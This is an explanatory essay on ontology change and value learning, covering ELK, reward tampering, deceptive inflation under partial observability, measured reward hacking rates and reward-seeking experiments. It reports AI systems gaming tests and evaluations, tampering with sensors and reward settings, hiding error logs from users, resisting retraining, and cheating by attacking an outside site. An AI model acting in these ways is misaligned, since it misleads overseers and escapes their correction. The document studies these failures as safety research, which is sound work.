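Suppose the system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. In one world, a mass killing is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. The person would much prefer a world without the killing but will probably not notice it in the pictures. The person will rank a world low if its pictures include news photographs of graves. But Wentworth points out that the system may then learn only that people prefer killings that stay out of the news.

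Suppose the system can either try to prevent the killing, which works 90% of the time, or keep photographers out of the country, which always keeps graves out of the pictures. When prevention fails, graves appear in the pictures 60% of the time. The person approves of any outcome in which they see no graves, so they approve 94% of the time if the system tries prevention and every time if it censors. A system that maximises approval therefore chooses censorship.

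The system could instead ask the person to rank its actions. The person would then have to predict each action's results, which takes time and an accurate model of the world. Some actions may not fit into the person's model at all, as when someone from before modern science has to judge a plan involving genetic engineering.

Watching how people behave doesn't reveal all their values either. If a person's utility is a sum of separate terms and a decision affects only the third, they can decide by comparing values of that term alone. This is how someone can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai whom they have never thought about. But if none of their choices affects the stranger, an observer can't tell from those choices how much they care.

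Like Kosoy's donor in Dominica, people may never find out whether they got what they wanted. Decision theory allows for this, because an agent can maximise expected utility without learning the actual utility.

It is harder to say what the system should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. They want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that ghosts are happy, and there are no ghosts. The system will make wrong predictions if it plans with the person's model, but its own model may not contain the variable the person cares about. Wentworth doesn't think every case is like this. Trees, for example, form a pattern that an alien with a very different model could also find, because examining one tree helps predict others.

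### Does the system need the person's beliefs as well?

In a review of Wentworth's post, Kosoy calls the problem important but not very new, because it closely resembles de Blanc's ontological crisis. De Blanc translated a goal from an agent's old model to its new one, and Wentworth asks how to translate a goal from a person to a machine. Kosoy mainly criticizes Wentworth for treating the person's model as fixed. People learn, so they have something closer to a prior over many possible models, and their values must already apply to all of them.

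Kosoy sketches how this could work. The designers start with a basic model, which has a few states, a reward *r* for each, and only loose rules about how one state leads to another. Every hypothesis the agent considers is a more detailed version of the basic model. It comes with a map ι from its own states to the basic ones, and the reward for a detailed state *s* is

$$R(s)=r(\iota(s))$$

In the cold store, the basic states might be "vaccine usable" and "vaccine spoiled". One hypothesis adds a compressor and another adds blocks of ice, and each specifies which of its states count as "usable". The agent can then keep its goal while it learns what cools the store.

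The basic model never changes, so it must be loose enough to fit whatever the agent discovers. For example, if it rules out splitting a carbon atom, no hypothesis in which carbon atoms split can be a version of it. Two hypotheses could also make the same predictions but have different maps, like the two ways of matching freezers that behave alike. Kosoy leaves open how well an agent could learn in such cases.

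Kosoy and Abram Demski think an AI system should adopt the person's prior along with their utility function. Otherwise the person could have good reason to distrust the system's plans, even if its utility function were perfect. Using the person's prior should not make the system less capable, because any evidence that ought to persuade the person to accept a better model will also persuade a system that starts from the same prior. Kosoy suggests that the system could still outperform the person because it has different sensors and actions, including access to a programmable computer.

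Some readers disliked this proposal because human beliefs are often irrational. Its defenders answer that they mean the prior people would endorse on reflection. They would also have the system learn how people think one should respond to discovering that something they valued doesn't exist, instead of applying a general formula for matching models. This seems a sensible answer to the question about ghosts, but it requires the system to learn a second thing about people, which may be at least as hard to find as their values.

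Another reader asked why the problem wouldn't solve itself, since a very capable system will understand what people mean by their words. One reply, which Soares also argued, was that a system can understand what people mean and have no motive to act on it. The reader called this a separate problem. But a person and a system may also have different concepts of something such as a "fusion power plant". The person's concept may include safety rules, while the system's may cover only the most efficient way to produce fusion.

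### Looking for diamond in the model

Yudkowsky suggested several ways for a diamond maximiser to find diamond in a learned model, none of them complete. The first is to limit the agent to hypotheses in a readable causal language, such as dynamic Bayesian networks, which describe the world as variables at successive moments and record which influence which. These networks can represent any computer program that uses a limited amount of memory, so the restriction sacrifices little predictive power. Unlike AIXI's programs, they let designers ask what caused a picture.

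This language may be too general, because the best network might predict the world by simulating some other program, and that program would be as unreadable as before. Yudkowsky would therefore prefer a richer language with objects and categories of similar things. He hopes that the best explanation of the agent's observations would then already contain diamond as one of its numbered categories. Nobody has shown that such a language exists.

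The designers would still need to find the right category. They could search the model for something that matches a description of carbon, such as an object made of six protons, six neutrons and six electrons that shares electrons with four similar objects around it. The agent could repeat the search whenever its model changed. But the designers would have to guess roughly how a model they have never seen represents carbon.

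The description can also settle questions that its writers never considered. About 1.1% of natural carbon atoms have seven neutrons. An atom fits the description only if it and its four neighbours all have six, which is true of about 95% of the atoms in an ordinary diamond (0.989<sup>5</sup>), so the agent would ignore about one in twenty.

Designers who can't describe diamond could define it as the cause of pictures of diamonds. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, considers an agent that learns about strawberries from a teacher's examples. The teacher wants the agent to learn that the strawberry is the object causing the image, not the image. Yudkowsky warns that an agent that learns to identify the image as the strawberry may put a picture of one in front of its webcam.

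A picture has many causes, though, including the fruit, the lamp and the person who took the photograph. Christiano noticed a stranger problem for agents advanced enough to think about distant civilisations. Suppose an agent believes that such a civilisation is running 999 simulated copies of it, all with the same observations as the original. The agent should then be 99.9% sure its pictures come from a simulation, and the civilisation would control what "the cause of pictures of diamonds" refers to.

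If several things in the model match a description or a cause, the agent could ask its programmers which one they meant. This is better than optimising a mixture of all the matches, especially when they call for different plans. The agent might find its programmers more easily by looking for whatever caused its code than by looking for objects made of carbon. The programmers could also inspect the model, but they would have to repeat this after every change. People can answer questions about the model only if they understand what it represents, and if they don't, they will need the system to tell them.

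### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report published by the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a system to do this. In their example, an AI system operates the machinery of a vault with a diamond inside. Its predictor takes in the camera's view so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system looks for a plan whose video they will like.

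The plan it finds might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. People could install more cameras, but a sufficiently capable system might fool those too. Yet to predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

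People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, such as simple plans from a weaker system. Two very different reporters would do well on these cases. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond's position is inside the vault. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video, so its answers differ from the translator's only when that person would be wrong.

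Labelling mistakes in the training data favour the simulator. If people label 50 of 10,000 cases wrongly, a perfect translator disagrees with 50 labels and a perfect simulator with none. If people make no mistakes, both reporters match every label, so the data can't distinguish between them.

Christiano and colleagues then looked for a penalty that would favour the translator. For each one they tried, they could describe a case in which training might still produce the simulator.

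| Penalise a reporter for | Why this might favour the translator | Why the simulator might still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It doesn't need a whole model of human reasoning | With a huge predictor, translation may be even more complex |
| Computing time | It can reuse the predictor's work | The human reasoning needed in training may be easy to simulate |
| Relying on late steps of the prediction | It doesn't need the finished video | What people will believe may be clear before what is true |
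| Working with many different predictors | It depends on the details of one predictor | The simulator can check for that predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
| Inconsistent answers across cases | Its answers come from a single model | The simulator may learn to keep its stories consistent |

A large change of ontology can change whether the complexity penalty selects a translator or a simulator. Suppose a simulator takes 10 million bits to write down. If the predictor uses concepts close to ours, a translator might take only 1 million, and the penalty would select the translator. If the predictor models the room as quantum fields, a translator might take 20 million, and the penalty would select the simulator.

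The third row is less obvious. A robber might first tamper with the camera so that nobody could ever discover a theft, and then take the diamond only if nobody is around. After the tampering, the predictor can't yet determine whether there will be a theft, but it can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter under pressure to answer early could output "safe" at that point.

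Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. These counterexamples show that the methods aren't guaranteed to work, not that training would usually produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues doubted that new physics was the most likely source of trouble, and worried more that a system might do some of its thinking in a messy way that people would not recognise as concepts at all.

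The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, focuses on detecting when a predictor forecasts, for an unusual reason, that the diamond will look safe. This could catch tampering without translating the whole model, but it might also flag a legitimate way of protecting the diamond that is merely unfamiliar.

### What researchers had established by 2026

The most general result is negative and comes from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026). The paper represents the problem with causal diagrams that show which variables the developers can observe. The reward in training can depend only on those variables. An answer counts as honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable.

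Two theorems concern agents that perform optimally under every change of circumstances. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every such agent will reproduce the evaluator's judgment instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that does this. For example, engineers might correctly label every program in a training set but miss subtle bugs in programs designed to fool them. Predicting the correct labels and predicting the engineers' labels work equally well until the agent meets those programs.

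The second theorem assumes the training method doesn't distinguish between agents that do equally well, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine an agent's internal workings or favour some kinds of agent over others. It also shows only that training may go wrong, not how often.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables, so their ontologies don't differ. Honest reporting is therefore difficult even when nothing has to be translated. They also ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable that matches nothing in the agent's model, which is the same problem as with the ghosts.

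The experimental evidence is more piecemeal. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe several earlier experiments. In one from 2017, people sometimes rewarded a simulated robot hand for hovering in front of a ball it was supposed to grasp, because on video the hand seemed to be holding the ball. In 2024, researchers found that language models could mislead people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs. Other researchers have sometimes been able to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, even when the model's output is false.

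The last finding is encouraging for direct translation. But researchers can check such a method only on statements whose truth they already know, and the reporter has to work when they don't know the truth. In 2026 Friedl and colleagues still hoped others would work on practical training methods, benchmarks, and test models with hidden knowledge.

### Learning from mistaken feedback

Lang and Forré propose a different use for a model of what people believe. If the robot hand is hovering in front of the ball and a person praises it because they think it is holding the ball, the system should conclude that they value the hand holding the ball.

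Their theory describes each course of events ξ by how strongly it has certain features, such as "the hand holds the ball". The person may see only an observation *o* and form a belief about the features. Let λ(ξ) be the list of true feature strengths, ε(*o*) the list of strengths that the person believes in, and *R* the list of values that the person attaches to the features. The true value *G* and the person's feedback *G<sub>O</sub>* are then

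$$G(\xi)=\sum_i \lambda_i(\xi)\,R_i,\qquad G_O(o)=\sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\,R_i$$

If the system knows λ and ε, it can use the feedback to solve for *R* and then calculate the true value. One of their examples concerns someone who judges computer code and sometimes overlooks security flaws. With some invented scores, it might look like this:

| | What the person believes | What is true | Feedback | True value |
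|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | It works | It works but has a flaw | 3 | −7 |
| Program B | It works but has a flaw | It works but has a flaw | −7 | −7 |

The system can infer from the feedback on A that working code is worth 3, and then from the feedback on B that a flaw is worth −10. It can therefore correct the score for A, even though the person never noticed A's flaw. Without B, any value for flaws would fit the feedback, and the system might even learn to add flaws.

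In general, the feedback determines the true values if each possible list of true feature strengths is a weighted sum of lists the person sometimes believes are correct. Lang and Forré call a model of the person's beliefs complete when it meets this condition. The person can make mistakes, but has to recognise every kind of problem at least some of the time.

### When a richer model can stand in for the person's

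Nobody has a full list of the features that people care about. Lang and Forré therefore ask when the system can use its own features instead. Let λ̂ and ε̂ be the versions of λ and ε in the system's ontology. A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ that converts the system's features into the person's. It must convert both the facts and the person's beliefs correctly:

$$\Psi\,\hat\lambda(\xi)=\lambda(\xi),\qquad \Psi\,\hat\epsilon(o)=\epsilon(o)$$

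Suppose the system divides the area in and around the vault into 1,000 small cells, 200 of them inside the vault, and records whether the diamond is in each cell. Ψ computes the person's feature "the diamond is in the vault" by adding up the entries for those 200 cells. If a robber takes the diamond and fakes the video, λ̂ has to place the diamond outside the vault, while ε̂ has to place it inside, because the person believes it is still there.

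If Ψ exists and the system's model is complete, any feature values that reproduce the person's feedback will also give the right value for every course of events. The person's values can be rewritten in the system's features without changing the feedback or the true values they produce. Because the model is complete, any other feature values that fit the feedback must give those same true values.

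Ψ has to exist, but the system never has to find it. This is an advantage over de Blanc's method, which has to find a particular match and can settle on the wrong one. Lang and Forré also need predictions of human beliefs to interpret the feedback, which makes the human simulator useful, although Christiano and colleagues wanted to avoid it as a reporter.

A richer model can be harder to complete, though, because it makes distinctions that the feedback may not settle. For example, a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid have 16 possible arrangements, but a person watching from below can't tell the upper row from the lower one. If a reward function adds 1 for pressing in one arrangement and subtracts 1 in its mirror image, the person's feedback stays the same, but what the system should do changes. The problem disappears if the designers specify in advance that mirror images have equal value.

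Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activity of a large AI model as λ̂. For ε̂, they suggest either prompting the same model to think like a typical human evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version of it. The system would learn feature values from the activity used as ε̂ and apply them to the activity used as λ̂. They consider imitating human beliefs the most speculative step. A prompt may change what a model writes without changing its internal activity in the same way. They have not tested the proposal.

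Their theory also requires exact translations and assumes that a person's values are a weighted sum of features. It takes λ, the true strength of each feature, as given. For ghosts, λ could be zero everywhere, so their happiness would add nothing to the value of any outcome. Someone who had valued ghosts might instead decide that remembering the dead was what mattered. That decision has to be made when specifying λ, before translating between ontologies.

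### Could ordinary facts be enough?

Researchers who responded to the 2021 report argued that finding concepts automatically would be suspiciously powerful. They considered a method that trains a reporter on easy cases and guarantees that it never outputs "yes" when the true answer is "no". The method also guarantees that the reporter correctly outputs "yes" in at least one case outside the easy ones.

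Such a method could be repeated, because each new "yes" is certain to be right and people can add it to the training data for another reporter. As long as they can keep finding predictors that do useful calculations, the process can stop only when it has covered every case.

Some of those cases would involve extending a concept to something unfamiliar. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog seems healthy, but it will starve because it can't digest ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. So the reporter shouldn't extend "healthy" to the dog, but it can extend "in the vault" to the diamond. To make that distinction, it seems to need information about what people want from dogs and diamonds. But the training data contain only answers to factual questions, so it is unclear where that information would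 come from.

One reply is that the argument assumes its surprising conclusion from the start, because it supposes that every case has a true answer and that useful predictors exist for ever larger sets of cases. If some of those cases depend on human values, this is already a very strong assumption, so the conclusion gives little reason to doubt the method on ordinary cases.

Another reply is that the reporter doesn't need to answer every question. It could output "unclear" if someone grinds the diamond to dust, and the system could look for plans that leave the diamond clearly in the vault. The researchers answered that recognising an unclear case also requires knowledge of human values. For example, someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would see nothing unclear about the dog.

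They had not formally proved that such a method is impossible, or shown that the repeated process would ever reach every case. The guarantees are also much stronger than those machine learning usually provides. If each round had a 0.1% chance of adding a false "yes", the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without one would be only 37%.

The second reply works fairly well for the vault, because people want the diamond to stay roughly as it is and can reject any plan that changes it in a strange way. It works less well for an agent that must make as much diamond as possible. Such an agent has a reason to look for unfamiliar materials that are easier to make and still count as diamond, and its designers may not know enough about those materials to recognise which cases are unclear.

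## How does this compare with specifying rewards in reinforcement learning?

Engineers usually train an AI system by setting up a source of reward and adjusting the system until its behaviour earns a lot of it. They rarely search a learned model for the thing they value. Wyeth and Hutter cite the hypothesis behind this practice, computer scientist Richard Sutton's idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some number the agent receives.

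In theory, a reward function is much the same as a utility function over states. It takes the true state of the world and returns a number, so a designer who wants cold vaccine can give a reward of 1 to every state in which the vaccine is cold. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that for an agent acting in the wider world, the state might be that of the entire universe as physics describes it. A reward function over those states would have the diamond maximiser's problem as soon as the agent's model of physics changed.

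In practice, a reward function is a program that reads a thermometer, runs tests on a piece of code or predicts how people would rate an answer. It takes readings and text as input, not the agent's concepts, so it has the same strength and weakness as a goal about observations.

### Three ways for a reward to fail

| Failure | Example in the cold store |
|---|---|
| The reward function is wrong | It rewards any temperature below 8 degrees, so the agent freezes the vaccine and ruins it |
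| The agent tampers with the inputs | The agent packs the thermometer in ice |
| Learned features stop tracking what they tracked | A network trained on photographs learned to reward frost on the pipes, and the store gets new pipes that never frost over |

Designers can rewrite a wrong function, and they can retrain the network on photographs of the new pipes. Neither repair helps with the ice, because even a perfect function would receive a false reading. Designers often learn a reward function from data because they can't write a good one by hand, but *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* warns that optimising a learned substitute can be dangerous, for example because the substitute leaves out side effects.

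In an ontological crisis, the agent's description of the world changes, but the store, the thermometer and the reward program can all stay the same. The change affects the reward only if the program reads the agent's beliefs. It can also affect the agent's behaviour if training has given the agent goals defined in terms of its own concepts.

### Diagrams of tampering

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it can affect, to study tampering. The reward at time *t* is *R*(*S<sub>t</sub>*; Θ<sub>t</sub>), where *S<sub>t</sub>* is the state and Θ<sub>t</sub> represents the settings of the reward program. If the agent's actions can change the settings, a path of arrows leads from an action through the settings to a reward. The agent can have a reason to tamper only if such a path exists. The diagram can't prove that the agent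 has such a reason, because an arrow shows only a possible influence.

The main example is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the program initially rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes by a user, the user corrects the reward settings. The agent can also change them by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reward maximiser changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then collects both.

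One remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is for the agent to judge the future by its current reward function. At time *k*, it replaces the first of these sums with the second:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The agent can't gain by making its future settings more generous, because the second sum doesn't include them. But its later actions still follow whatever settings it has by then, and its behaviour depends on whether it plans for this.

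| Agent | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Changes the settings, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current function and plans for its own later change | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores its own later change | Does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds after the correction |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence about the intended function | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

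The agent that plans for its own change protects its original standard, as the safe chess player did, but here that standard is wrong. The agent that ignores the change accepts correction but doesn't guard its settings against accidents.

These results hold only if the settings affect the world solely through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the settings, for instance, the agent might change them to show that it was willing to cooperate. The agent that learns from the user has an incentive to learn more about the intended function, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate the user by force to do so.

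### When the reward function reads the agent's beliefs

To deal with tampered inputs, Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's idea of rewarding the agent according to its beliefs about the state. This brings back the problem of ontology change.

Suppose the agent stores its belief about the vaccine as two numbers, the probability that it is cold and the probability that it is not, and the reward function returns the first number. The belief (0.9, 0.1) then earns 0.9. If further training reverses the order of the two probabilities, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9) and earns 0.1, although the vaccine has not changed. The agent could then get its reward back to 0.9 by letting the vaccine warm up.

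An agent that plans for a change to its predictive model may have a reason to preserve the current one, which could mean resisting further training. It could also accept the new model if the reward function changed to match, which would require a translation like the one de Blanc was looking for. An agent that ignores future changes to its model has no reason to resist them, but the old reward function may then give the wrong rewards when applied to the new model.

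Everitt and colleagues' result requires correct reading, which they argue is possible in principle because an agent that leaves its predictive model alone keeps a stable relationship between the world and its beliefs. That seems right about tampering, but ordinary learning can also change the relationship. Their analysis identifies agents that would not interfere with the model, but it does not show how to carry a reward function from one model to the next.

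Engineers have a rough workaround for this when they build a reward model on top of a language model's internal features. If they replace the language model, they can train a new reward model on the same human ratings, which still apply because they are about texts. But two reward models that give the same scores to every rated text may score other texts differently.

### When people see only part of what happened

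Many of these ratings come from people who choose the better of two examples of a system's behaviour. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when people see only part of the behaviour. In one example, an AI assistant installs software while a person reads the log. The assistant can hide error messages, so the person can't tell from an empty log whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried.

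Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, failure is worth −5 because it leaves the computer in a mess, and not trying is worth 0. Hiding errors lowers the value by 1, whatever the outcome. Someone who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, so they value the empty log at 0.2 × −6 = −1.2. A success looks the same whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, and the person values it at 6.

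| | True value | Value judged from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | −0.5 | 2.4 |
| Do not install | 0 | −1.2 |

This person's feedback trains the assistant to hide errors, which is the worst of the three options. Showing errors would score higher only if the person thought an empty log meant a hidden failure more than 83% of the time.

Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". In a different failure, which they call "overjustification", the system gives up some actual performance to avoid looking worse than it is. For example, it might fill the log with details that the person doesn't want to read. They prove that if the policy that looks best isn't the best, it must show at least one of these failures. The result assumes that the state fully determines what the person sees.

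The reason is simple. Let *J* be a policy's true value, *E*<sup>+</sup> the average amount by which people overrate its results and *E*<sup>−</sup> the average amount by which they underrate them. Its apparent value is then

$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+E^{+}-E^{-}$$

A policy that looks better than the best one but is actually worse must have a larger *E*<sup>+</sup> or a smaller *E*<sup>−</sup>.

Lang and colleagues then used a simulated person to test training that takes the person's beliefs into account. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of the four cases. The adapted training found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because the feedback couldn't show how much the person minded hidden errors when the installation succeeded.

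Lang and Forré's later theory replaces beliefs about whole sequences of events with beliefs about features. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a reward model whose only input is the current observation. This model has to give the same score to two situations that produce the same observation, even if one is much better. Giving it the inferred probabilities of the hidden states can allow it to score them differently, provided the inferences are accurate.

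The software example doesn't involve a change of ontology, because the person and the assistant describe the computer in the same terms. The person would judge correctly if they could see everything. Lang and colleagues do mention translation as a difficulty for another solution, in which people ask the system what it did.

### Measured reward hacking

Evaluators say a model is reward hacking when it gets a high score by exploiting the scoring or the setup instead of doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a model receives no reward during an evaluation. The model's cheating is evidence of what it learned to do for reward in training.

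METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found reward hacking in 0.7% of OpenAI's o3 runs on a broad set of software tasks and in at least 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. On one of the research tasks, o3 eventually hacked in every run. The higher rate on the research tasks may be partly because o3 could see the whole scoring program.

After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably thought that its actions were what the user wanted. METR also tried adding instructions to one task, with 20 runs per version. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports reward hacking in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% with an instruction not to cheat, 70% with an instruction not to reward hack, and 95% with an instruction to use only methods the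 designer probably intended. A difference of ten percentage points is only two runs, so these figures mainly show that the instructions didn't solve the problem.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could do honestly or by a shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took the shortcut, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero took it in 13.9% of runs. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but had much less reinforcement learning, took it in 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages taking shortcuts, but the two models' later training differed in other ways too. Making the test environment harder to exploit cut the average shortcut rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, without reducing success at the tasks.

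In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) used two sets of tests for each of 30 programming tasks. The agent could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The gap is the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of hidden tests passed. Among the runs with the largest gaps, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though program size explained only a modest part of the variation. More capable models had smaller gaps. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad, because an agent can honestly try to combine the features and fail.

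Cheating can also make it hard to tell what a model can do. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long software tasks take people when GPT-5.6 Sol completes them with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either figure a robust measurement.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the British government institute AISI, reports that every model tested tried to cheat on the institute's cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear trend with capability. When it asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Rogero recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models went outside their tests and attacked the model-sharing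 site Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on those tests.

These rates are not directly comparable because the evaluators used different tasks and definitions. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) calls current measurement methods underdeveloped and notes that they often rely on another model to judge the transcripts.

The results also provide little evidence about ontology change. When o3 said that its plan went against the user's intention, it evidently had a usable concept of what the user wanted. METR contrasts this with an older program that played a boat-racing game and had no concept of what people intended the game to be about. o3 cheated even though it understood the task, so better translation between ontologies would not have stopped it.

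### Does training produce an agent that wants reward?

The main objection to treating reward as an agent's goal comes from Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward. He argues that training by reward need not produce such an agent.

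The argument is easiest to see in the simplest policy-gradient method, which changes a network's weights θ after each action by an amount proportional to

$$r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network takes action *a* in state *s*, and the gradient ∇<sub>θ</sub> is the change of weights that would raise that probability fastest. The reward *r* controls the size of the change, but the network doesn't need to receive it as an input. If a robot earns reward whenever the vaccine is cold, training may give it the goal of keeping the vaccine cold, keeping the thermometer reading low, or getting the reward itself, because all three would have earned the same reward in training.

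AIXI is different because its formula tells it to choose actions by the rewards it predicts. Turner limits his argument to policy-gradient training in which the agent doesn't plan with a model. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a disagreement with the writer Gwern, who thinks a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. *Two notions of a goal* separates the measure of success that shapes an agent from the states the agent tries to bring about. When training ends, the measure stops shaping the agent, though the agent can still pursue those states. If the agent keeps learning, both processes continue together.

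In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how much models act on their beliefs about the grader, the process that scores them. They used snapshots of o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They trained one copy of each snapshot on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and another on invented documents in which it rewarded honesty. The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

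| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78, which is strong evidence that the late snapshot acted on what it believed would earn reward. The test can't show whether it wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues assume that reward-seeking can vary with the kind of task.

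The result counts against a strong version of Turner's claim, that trained agents will not come to care about reward. It is compatible with the weaker version, that reward doesn't determine what they care about. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives further support to the weaker version. It found that models became more misaligned in other tests once they learned to reward hack, but that models that learned to hack under prompts describing hacking as aligned behaviour scored about as well as models that never learned to hack. Both groups of hackers were rewarded for cheating, but they generalised differently to other situations.

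If the weaker version is right, designers can't infer an agent's goal from its reward function. The agent may have a goal in terms of its own concepts, which can change as it learns. Ontology change would be a problem inside the trained agent, even if the reward program simply reads a thermometer and never needs translating.

### Training an agent to value diamonds

Turner applied his view to the diamond problem in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). He proposes starting with a network that already has a concept of diamond, then rewarding it for finding and collecting real diamonds before it is capable enough to think about the reward process. Training might then link its decisions to that concept. As the agent became more capable, it would have a reason to protect this value, by Omohundro's argument. Turner aims for an agent that makes a lot of diamonds among other things,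 not a pure maximiser.

Soares replied in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022). He expected the agent to pick up various goals that only correlated with collecting diamonds in training. If it pursued these goals to their limit, it would probably fill the universe with something other than diamond. He also argued that partial success would miss the point of the original problem, which was to learn how to direct a mind reliably at a chosen target.

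Soares is right that Turner solves an easier problem, though it may be the more useful one if pure maximisers are a bad idea. Even the easier problem requires the agent's concept of diamond to keep covering the right things as its model of the world improves, and protecting the link between that concept and the agent's decisions doesn't guarantee this.

### Unfamiliar inputs and new concepts

In 2020 Armstrong introduced the term "model splintering" for when an approach that seems safe in an imperfect model becomes dangerously underdefined in a more general one. In the cold store, frost on the pipes, a low thermometer reading and usable vaccine might always have occurred together. The agent could treat them as one thing until new pipes or a hidden heater caused one to occur without the others. This can happen when the agent meets a new situation or adopts new concepts, but most experiments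 have tested only new situations.

Goal misgeneralisation, for example, occurs when an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal there. Højmark and colleagues cite a well-known case from 2022, in which a game-playing agent earned reward for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so running there was a good way to get it. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end. The reward function was correct, but it had not distinguished between the two goals during training.

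An X-ray classifier trained without reinforcement learning made a similar mistake. It had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture instead of features of pneumonia, and Rogero notes that it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Reward models can also be fragile. *reWordBench* (Wu et al., 2025) found that some leading reward models did worse than chance when inputs were altered in ways that should not change which answer is better.

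In all three cases, the network stayed the same and its inputs changed. These cases are good evidence that training can leave a goal ambiguous, but they don't test what happens to a goal when the agent reorganises its model. The reversed belief in Everitt and colleagues' analysis is relevant to that question because the inputs stay the same while the meaning of the internal numbers changes, but it is a theoretical example rather than an experiment on a trained system.

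Højmark and colleagues' method may be useful for such an experiment. Their documents changed what the models believed about the grader but left the concept of a grader as it was. Researchers could instead use documents to teach a model that a familiar category contains two quite different kinds of thing, then see which kind it keeps pursuing.

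## Can utility be defined directly over physics?

A later discovery can show that a category such as carbon contains two kinds of thing. This presumably can't happen with the most basic constituents of the world, so a designer might define the agent's goal in terms of those.

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) describes a "physics challenge". He writes that, quantum effects aside, a truly well-defined goal for the whole future would specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time. But time may have no end, and an arrangement the agent reached earlier would usually not last. The agent would also need a value for each of more than a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros) possible arrangements. Most contain no stars, planets or people, so nobody has any experience to judge them by.

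The things people value may have no exact definition in terms of physics. Tegmark traces words such as "delicious", "beautiful" and "meaningful" to preferences that evolution happened to give people, and nothing guarantees that these words correspond to a precise set of particle arrangements. His example is an AI that must maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It encourages compassion and church attendance until it fully understands human beings and finds that souls do not exist.

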